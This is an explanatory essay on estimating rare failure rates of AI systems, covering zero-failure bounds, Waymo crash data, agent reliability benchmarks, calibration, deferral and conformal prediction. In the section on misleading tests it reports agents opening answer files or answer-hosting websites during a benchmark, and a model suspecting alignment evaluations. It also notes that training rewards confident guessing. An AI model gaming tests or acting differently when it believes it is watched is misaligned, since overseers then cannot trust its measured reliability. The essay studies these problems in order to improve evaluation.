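An operator that knows how its system can fail still has to estimate how often it will. The rate of common errors is easy to estimate. A bank that checks 10,000 payment decisions and finds 200 mistakes has a good idea of the error rate on similar payments. The rate of rare and expensive errors is much harder to estimate, because a test of affordable size will usually contain none.

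### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the bank tries its payment system on 300 large transfers and the system handles every one correctly. The true failure rate could still be 0.5%, since a system with that rate would complete 300 transfers without an error about 22% of the time. The test rules out only failure rates high enough to make a clean result very unlikely.

To put a number on this, let *p* be the probability of failure on each trial and *n* the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the probability of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that makes this probability less than 5%. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

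(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 300 transfers the bound is 1%, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that its system mishandles at most one large transfer in 100. Here, 95% confidence means that the method gives a bound below the true rate no more than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, provided *n* is above 30.

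The rule also gives the number of transfers the bank must test. To show that the system mishandles at most one large transfer in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 consecutive large transfers without a failure. At 100 a day, that takes 300 days. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the bank then needs about 47,000 transfers in total. Even a system with a true failure rate of one in 20,000, half of what the bank allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 transfers without a failure.

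These estimates assume independent trials, but AI errors tend to come in groups. Suppose the system is always right about some types of recipient and always wrong about others. Then 30,000 transfers to 300 types of recipient amount to only 300 trials, and the bank has shown only that the system gets at most 1% of types wrong. The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test, so it doesn't cover a scam that starts next month.

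Operators can overestimate risk when they combine the results of several tests that found no failures. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding the bounds from each test also adds up the pessimism built into them. Suppose a payment passes through ten software components, and the bank has tested each one 3,000 times without a failure. Each component's failure rate has an upper bound of 0.1%, so adding the bounds gives 1% for the whole chain. But the probability of seeing no failures in any of the ten tests depends on the sum of the ten failure rates, so the bank can use it to bound that sum directly at 0.1%, a tenth of the figure it gets by adding the separate bounds.

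### RAND's 275 million miles

In a 2016 report for RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no worse. They wrote the calculation in terms of *R*, the probability of completing a mile without a failure, and *C*, the level of confidence:

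C = 1 − Rⁿ

With R = 1 − 0.0000000109 and C = 0.95, *n* is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles.

This is the best case, since one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than putting an upper limit on it. The standard error in a count of *x* deaths is roughly √x, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96/√x either side of the estimate, as a fraction of the estimate. To get this down to 20%, the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

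*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This is a good reason to use exact methods when there are only a handful of crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above. The normal approximation is also reasonable with 96 deaths.

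Injury rates are much easier to estimate than death rates because injuries are about 70 times as common. A few million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not get the evidence they needed about deaths from test-driving alone before putting the cars into service.

### Waymo's crash record

Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost that far without a human driver, though mostly while carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million such miles through June 2026, in and around five American cities. Its cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas.

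A rate of 0.01 is too heavily rounded to work with, but the crash count can be calculated from Waymo's other figures. Waymo reports a 94.82% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes. If *E* is the number expected at the human rate and *O* is the number observed, then E − O = 55 and O/E = 0.0518. This gives about 58 expected crashes and 3 observed.

Three is a small number, so how far could luck explain it? The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare, independent events. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the average *λ* at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

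e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025

The upper end of the range is an average of 8.77 crashes. The lower end is 0.62, the average at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by the mileage gives between 0.002 and 0.032 crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars had between 85% and 99% fewer serious crashes than the 58 expected.

This is strong evidence, and Waymo could obtain it only because the gap between its cars and human drivers is so large. If its cars had been 20% safer than human drivers, they would have had about 46 serious crashes, with an interval from 34 to 61. That interval includes the 58 expected of human drivers, so the same mileage could not have shown that the cars were safer.

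The results for single cities are much weaker. The expected and observed counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages. The last column shows the highest rate that each city's record does not rule out at 95% confidence.

| Area | Million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Human rate per million miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
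| San Francisco | 82.4 | 32 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in these crashes in Atlanta, meaning its cars had none. But human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none either. Atlanta's record alone therefore doesn't rule out that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers there. The case for their safety in Atlanta relies on data from the other cities, which assumes that Atlanta's streets are similar.

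### What the crash rate leaves out

The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too little on freeways to compare. It also compares Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city its cars use most, but not for the time of day.

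Other choices make Waymo look worse than it is. Human drivers probably leave more crashes unreported than Waymo does, and Waymo does not correct the serious-injury benchmark for this. Late police reports could shrink the estimated reduction, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it has the report. Even if three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be at least 77%.

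The record provides much less evidence about deaths. Waymo does not report them separately and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275-million-mile standard.

The mileage also combines many versions of the software, so the crash record is better evidence of how well Waymo develops and checks its software than of how safe the next release will be. Waymo uses the record in roughly this way, deciding whether a release is ready from a separate safety case and afterwards using the crash record to check that process.

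A more basic limit is that the figure counts only crashes in which something touches a Waymo car. A car that drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody adds nothing to the total, nor does one that blocks a flooded street, unless another vehicle runs into it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a safety engineers' mailing list, the author, who also wrote the book *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, argues that net failure rates miss concentrations of risk that matter for public acceptance, such as negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another.

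An average over all crashes can also hide a concentration in one type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so they do not show whether Waymo's cars brake too sharply or other drivers follow too closely.

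It makes sense to estimate a separate failure rate for each hazard by dividing the number of failures by the number of times the system faced it. To show that its self-driving cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, a company would need about 3,000 encounters with stopped buses without a violation, however many miles the cars had driven elsewhere.

### Why agents need repeated runs

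The natural trial for an AI agent is a task. Most agent benchmarks run each task once and report the share that succeed, but the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. An accuracy of 90% could therefore describe an agent that always fails the same 10% of tasks, or one that has a 10% chance of failing any task.

One agent always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other ten. Run five times on a randomly chosen task, it has a 90% chance of succeeding every time. The other agent has a 90% chance on every attempt at every task. If its attempts are independent, its chance of five successes in a row is

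0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

If *p* is the success rate on a task, the chance of succeeding on all *k* runs is pᵏ, and the average of this over all tasks is called *pass^k*. The similarly named *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For the erratic agent, pass@5 is 99.999%. Pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can try five solutions and keep one that works, but a bank whose agent issues refunds needs pass^k because every run affects a customer.

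The distinction also affects what an operator can do about the failures. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to guidance from the US standards agency, points out that failures on a fixed set of tasks allow targeted fixes. A bank could stop giving its agent those ten kinds of task, but it couldn't do the same with an agent that might fail at anything.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

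Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the fullest attempt to measure failure rates before deployment, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as searching the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and in its airline tasks the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used the remaining 26.

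Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers removed deliberate randomness from the models where they could, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They then reworded the instructions, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and changed the format of dates and data. They also introduced faults that a retry could fix, such as timeouts, into 20% of the agents' calls to other software. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

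The table gives the main measures. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed | Whether a task always ends the same way |
| Trajectory consistency | 1 − average difference between the actions in two runs | Whether the agent takes the same steps, in the same order |
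| Resource consistency | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean | Whether cost and time are steady |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 | How much faults, new formats or new wording hurt |
| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence | Whether confidence separates good answers from bad |
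| Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure | Overall quality of the stated confidence |
| Safety | 1 − (probability of breaking a rule × average severity when it happens) | Expected harm from broken rules |

The study also scores calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average so that good scores elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster.

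An agent can score high on outcome consistency by failing every time, so an operator should look at this measure only alongside accuracy. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent succeeds 12.9% of the time and scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, while GPT-5.5 succeeds 62.8% of the time and scores 0.60.

### What the study found

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that, across both benchmarks, accuracy varied far more (16.7% to 80.0%) than overall reliability (0.69 to 0.87). The most accurate agent had a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so its confidence barely helped identify its mistakes.

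Most agents handled technical faults well, but many had more trouble with reworded instructions. The agent with the highest reliability score on GAIA kept 99% of its accuracy when tools failed but only 77% when the researchers reworded the instructions, a drop from 68.5% to about 53%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks increase this sensitivity to wording, because an agent that interprets a question slightly differently may start a completely different search.

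Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a safety score of 0.96. The model broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high, so the score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. Few airlines would accept violations in one case out of 16, even with a score this high.

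The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The evidence for this on τ-bench is mixed, as a comparison with Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows.

| Score on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Brier score | 0.695 | 0.844 |
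| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points while outcome consistency hardly changed. But with only 26 tasks, a single task that went from erratic to steady could account for the whole change in consistency. The shortfall in overall reliability fell by about two-fifths, from 0.19 to 0.11, while the error rate fell by about half, so by this measure reliability did not lag by much. GAIA provides better evidence that reliability lags accuracy. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on it than their predecessors but no more reliable.

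Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. It used only two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do, and tested each agent with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Another language model judged the safety violations and could be wrong. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and removing randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

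*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of the study, also considers whether reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think it would for high-stakes work at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, but they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to get there. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, so they reject the forecast from a straight line through their results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

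Benchmarks of this size could not confirm such accuracy, whoever is right about the trend. By the zero-failure bound, confirming 99.9% accuracy requires about 3,000 different tasks without a failure, and confirming 99.999% requires about 300,000. The two benchmarks have 191 tasks in total. Running each task five times shows how much an agent's results vary between runs, but it adds little information about tasks outside the set.

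The scores also become outdated quickly. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, and Princeton had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the final results. Developers have released stronger models since. Operators can adopt the study's method, but should run it on their own tasks with the model they intend to use.

### When the test itself misleads

A measured failure rate depends partly on the test. When Princeton researchers audited their set-up for GAIA, they found that agents could open a file containing the answers, and that many had gone straight to websites hosting copies of the answers. Other faults made the agents look worse, such as a missing piece of software that caused them to fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. The researchers fixed these problems and corrected their formula for outcome consistency, which had given zero to any task whose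 five runs did not all agree.

The audit also found a subtler leak, in which some file paths contained the name of the benchmark, so an agent could work out that it was in a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test will not necessarily behave better, but if it does break fewer rules, its measured failure rate will be too low. Running more of the same tests would then narrow the interval around the wrong number, making the estimate look more certain than it is. Test cases built from an operator's real records are harder to distinguish from ordinary work, though nobody can be sure that a model has not noticed the test.

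### Simulation, near misses and silent trials

Since real trials are slow and costly, operators look for evidence they can collect faster.

Simulation can produce thousands of rare situations in a day. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are useful evidence about the kinds of crashes that people cause, but they do not cover new kinds that the software might cause, such as driving into a flood after detecting it. Simulated road users also behave only as programmers expect.

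Near misses and minor accidents are more common than disasters, so they give a usable count sooner. But an estimate based on them assumes a known ratio between minor and serious events, and that assumption can be wrong. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's cars, which had about 183 injury crashes, would have had about ten serious ones, but they had three. The human ratio overestimated the risk in this case, but the same method would underestimate it for a system that rarely makes small mistakes and occasionally makes enormous ones.

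Near misses also require judgement. When a safety driver takes the wheel from a driverless car, the developer has to work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse each incident to decide this, but the developer has a stake in the answer.

In a **silent trial**, often called shadow mode, the system receives real cases and records its decisions, but nobody acts on them. The bank could run a new fraud model this way for months while the old one stayed in use. This would probably give the best evidence a bank can get before deployment, because it tests the model on real cases without exposing customers to the new model's mistakes.

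A silent trial, in which the new model's decisions have no effect, still misses some failures. If the old model blocks a payment that the new one would have approved, the bank may never learn which was right. Criminals do not adapt to a model that has no effect on them, so the trial gives little evidence of how long the model will keep working against them. Silent trials work worst for agents and cars, whose later decisions depend on the results of earlier ones. Once a silent agent would have sent a different email from the one the employee sent, the rest of the conversation no longer tests it. People react to the system only when it makes real decisions, which is one reason to release it to a few users first.

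### Adding earlier evidence

An operator usually has some evidence about the failure rate before testing begins. The bank may have years of records from an earlier version of its system. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst uses such records to judge how probable each failure rate is before the test (the *prior*), then updates those probabilities with the test results.

With a prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a test with no failures gives almost the same bound as before, 3/(n + 1). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) extends the analysis to informative priors. In the simplest case, the earlier evidence counts as extra trials. If the old records are worth 20,000 failure-free transfers, the bank needs only 10,000 more to reach 30,000.

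The weakness is obvious: somebody has to decide what the old records are worth for a new system. A more cautious method asks for less. Suppose the bank requires a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, and its engineers are 90% sure, from earlier evidence, that the true rate is no more than one in 100,000. The bank then assumes the worst about everything else. If the engineers are right, the rate is exactly one in 100,000. If they are wrong, it is just above one in 10,000, which is the unacceptable rate that a test is least likely to expose. After *n* transfers without a failure, the odds that the system is unacceptable are

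(0.1 / 0.9) × e^(−n × (0.0001 − 0.00001))

The bank needs about 8,300 transfers, far fewer than 30,000, to bring the probability that the system is unacceptable down to 5%. But if the engineers are only 50% sure, it needs about 32,700, so the earlier evidence doesn't reduce the number of transfers needed. The reduction therefore depends almost entirely on how much confidence the engineers can justify. Their confidence should drop sharply when a developer replaces the system's underlying model.

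## Making the system state its uncertainty and hand over doubtful cases

A failure rate describes a large batch of cases, so a bank can't use it to predict which of tomorrow's payments its AI system will get wrong. If the system also gives each decision a confidence score, and the score is usually lower when the decision is wrong, the bank can accept the high-confidence decisions and pass the doubtful ones to a person or a simpler procedure. This is called deferral, and it can make a system worth using even if it would make too many errors on its own.

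An image classifier already produces a probability for each possible answer, which can serve as its confidence. Language models compute similar probabilities for each piece of text, but companies that sell access to a model often hide them, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues point out in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). Operators can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Weather services run a forecast dozens of times with small variations to produce an *ensemble*. If 12 of 50 runs exceed 40°C, the estimated chance of exceeding that temperature is 24%.

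### Calibration and discrimination

A system is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration alone does not show which answers are likely to be wrong. If the payment system that is right 98% of the time attached 98% confidence to every payment, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the bank would not know which payments to check.

For confidence to help find failures, it must also *discriminate*, meaning that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, as in the sepsis study, but here it compares right and wrong answers instead of sick and healthy patients, and ties count as half. The payment system above has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

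To measure calibration, an analyst sorts the answers into bands by confidence and finds the gap in each band between average confidence and actual accuracy. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in band b − accuracy in band b|

A system can also be poorly calibrated but still have useful discrimination. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model assigned each a probability and spent about three weeks attempting them. The researchers excluded 13 problems that turned out to be badly stated or already solved. The model solved nine of the other 87.

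| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513, so the stated chances were off by 51 percentage points on average. But the AUC was 0.714, so successes tended to have higher stated chances than failures. The 17 problems with a stated chance of 75% or more included four of the nine successes, a success rate of 24%, compared with 7% for the rest. Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely, but a mathematician with limited time would probably have done better to start at the top of the model's list.

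Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. With enough past cases, an operator can replace each stated confidence level with the success rate observed at that level, so that "82%" might become "38%". This relabelling leaves the cases in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination.

A single summary score can hide the difference. Most researchers report the Brier score as the average squared error, so 0 is perfect, whereas the Princeton study subtracts that error from 1. On the usual scale, the payment system that is always 98% confident scores 0.0196, which looks excellent even though its confidence doesn't distinguish any of its errors from its correct answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never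 affects what it does.

### When to defer

Suppose a wrong decision on a large transfer costs $10,000 and a human review costs $50. If *p* is the chance that the system is wrong, accepting its decision has an expected cost of p × $10,000. Assuming the review catches the error, the bank should defer whenever

p × 10,000 > 50, so p > 0.005

The bank should therefore send a transfer for review whenever its chance of error exceeds 0.5%. This threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, so it does not depend on the system's overall accuracy.

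Discrimination determines how much money the rule saves. Two perfectly calibrated systems might each make 200 errors in 10,000 transfers. The first puts the chance of error at 2% every time, so the bank has to review every transfer, at a cost of $500,000. The second puts it at 19% for 1,000 transfers, which contain 190 of the errors, and at 0.11% for the other 9,000, which contain ten. The bank reviews only the 1,000, for $50,000, and loses $100,000 on the ten errors that get through, for a total cost of $150,000. Without reviews, either system would cost the bank $2 million.

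Real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch only 80%, each review prevents less loss on average, so the threshold rises to 0.625%. Staff time is also limited, so a team that can check only 500 transfers a day should check the 500 with the highest expected loss, even if thousands more exceed the threshold.

The rule also requires very fine calibration, because the bank has to distinguish 99.4% confidence from 99.6%. Many systems do not report confidence that precisely. If a language model gives its confidence in round numbers and never goes above 99%, the bank will review every transfer. To check that the accepted transfers have an error rate below 0.5%, the bank needs about 600 of them without an error, by the zero-failure bound, and many more if errors come in groups.

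### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a chosen error rate. It works with any model that can score the possible answers, even if its scores are badly calibrated. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) lists it among the ways to impose calibration on a language model from outside.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to diagnose skin lesions from photographs. The hospital has 99 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, none of them from the training data, and wants an error rate of 10%.

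1. For each of the 99 photographs, the hospital takes the probability that the system gave to the correct diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. The result is a score, which is high when the system did badly.
2. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with *n* cases and an error target α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Say the cut-off is 0.80.
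4. For each new photograph, it keeps every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.80, meaning a probability of at least 20%.

If the system gives a new photograph 93% for a harmless mole and 4% for melanoma, only the mole remains as a possible diagnosis, and the hospital can accept that answer. If it gives 55% for a mole and 35% for melanoma, both diagnoses remain, and the photograph goes to a dermatologist.

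The method works because, if the new photograph is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old scores. Ninety of those places are at or below the cut-off, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the correct diagnosis. Ties between scores can only raise that chance.

Stated exactly, the guarantee is that the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 90%, averaged over all the calibration cases and new cases the hospital might have drawn. It holds only if the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This is weaker than it sounds, in several ways:

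- The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration photographs. With 99 of them, the true figure for a particular hospital has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so one hospital could easily get 87% and another 93%.
- The 90% is also an average over patients. If 5% of the patients have melanoma, the sets could miss every melanoma and the hospital could still meet its target.
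- The accepted cases can have a higher error rate than the target. If 60% of photographs end up with a single diagnosis and all the errors fall among them, about 17% of the accepted diagnoses are wrong.
- If the hospital buys a new camera, the guarantee lapses, and nothing in the procedure raises an alarm.

A hospital worried about melanoma can calibrate separately for each diagnosis, which gives each its own guarantee. It then needs at least nine confirmed cases of each diagnosis for a 10% error target, and at least 199 for a 0.5% target, the figure in the bank's deferral rule.

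### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Because confidence and conformal sets can both become unreliable when cases change, an operator may add a detector that defers any input that differs too much from the training data. The simplest detector checks whether each variable falls within the range seen in training. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) defines unfamiliar weather this way. But a range check looks at each variable separately, so it would accept the €4,000 payment from a new phone at three in the morning.

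A stricter check tests whether the input lies outside the *convex hull* of the training data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training case. This can catch odd combinations of values. With many variables, however, computing the hull takes too much processing, and Zhang and colleagues cite an argument that nearly every new case would fall outside it anyway, so the check would raise the alarm too often to be useful.

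A more practical detector measures how far a new input is from the nearest training cases, often using the network's internal representations. The operator chooses a cut-off that, say, 99% of ordinary cases fall within. At 10,000 payments a day, that sends 100 ordinary payments to reviewers daily, even if the pattern of payments hasn't changed.

Even a good detector will miss some shifts. It cannot detect concept shift, such as the scam in which customers make the transfers themselves, because the inputs resemble the training data. A detector built on a network's internal representation also misses whatever that representation leaves out. If a driving network has learned to ignore smoke, its representations of a smoky street and a clear one may be too similar for the detector to distinguish.

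Unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) notes that record weather in one place may resemble conditions a global model has learned from elsewhere. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are probably most useful for gross faults, such as mud on a camera or an amount entered in the wrong currency. Operators should test a detector on input shifts they know about before relying on it for others.

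### The stated confidence of language models

*ConfidenceBench* tested how well 15 language models judge their own answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. Some needed spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and the rest were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave its confidence as a percentage each time.

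Someone who guessed at random among four options and reported 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this baseline. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newer models.

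ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That comparison is weak, because its score matches Claude's to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The models that were reasonably accurate but still lost to an honest guesser are better evidence that the two can diverge.

Stated confidence can be much less reliable on an unfamiliar kind of task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging a writer's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a confidence score mostly indicated which model had produced it. The most accurate agent in the Princeton study had a similar problem.

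*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that a stated percentage is more generated text, and that a model learns from its training data how people express confidence, not how often the model itself is right. The model's self-assessment also gets worse when the inputs shift, which is when an operator needs it most. An operator should therefore treat the percentage as a raw score. It can be useful once the operator has measured how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones on real cases and has recalibrated it. The operator needs to repeat both steps whenever the developer changes the model.

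### Why training can reward guessing

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), traces such errors to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that after this stage a model should invent facts at a rate no lower than the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

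Later training could teach the model to admit when it does not know, but most benchmarks discourage this. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

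According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so a model can earn more reward for making up a plausible answer than for responding "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model what an error costs. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error loses *L* points, a model with probability *p* of being right should answer only if

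p − L(1 − p) > 0, so p > L / (1 + L)

This is the bank's deferral rule in another form. Accepting a correct decision saves the $50 review, while accepting a wrong one costs $9,950 more than reviewing it. L is the ratio of these amounts, 199, which gives a threshold of 99.5%.

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on 4,326 factual questions, with penalties of up to 9 for wrong answers. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. With the penalties stated, every model scored higher when it answered twice, compared the two answers, and declined if they were inconsistent than when it answered once.

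The experiment supports asking twice, at least for factual questions. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks cause the guessing, because nobody retrained a model under the new scoring to see whether it became more honest. Without waiting for that test, an operator can state the penalty for an error in its own prompts and measure the results.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is an unusually good test of AI under unfamiliar conditions because forecasters find out within days whether they were right. AI weather models learn from past weather, and many now beat physics-based models on average. Zhang and colleagues asked whether this advantage holds in record-breaking weather.

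Zhang and colleagues defined a record separately for each calendar month and each cell of a global grid, using data from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, land areas outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighbouring cells in one heatwave counted separately. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. All four are *deterministic*, meaning they give one value and no probabilities.

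The AI models mostly outperformed HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (the interval between a forecast and the weather it predicts). The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and the shortfall grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

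#### The objection to judging only the extremes

Biegert, Allen and colleagues objected in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026) that choosing the cases by their outcome biases the comparison. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

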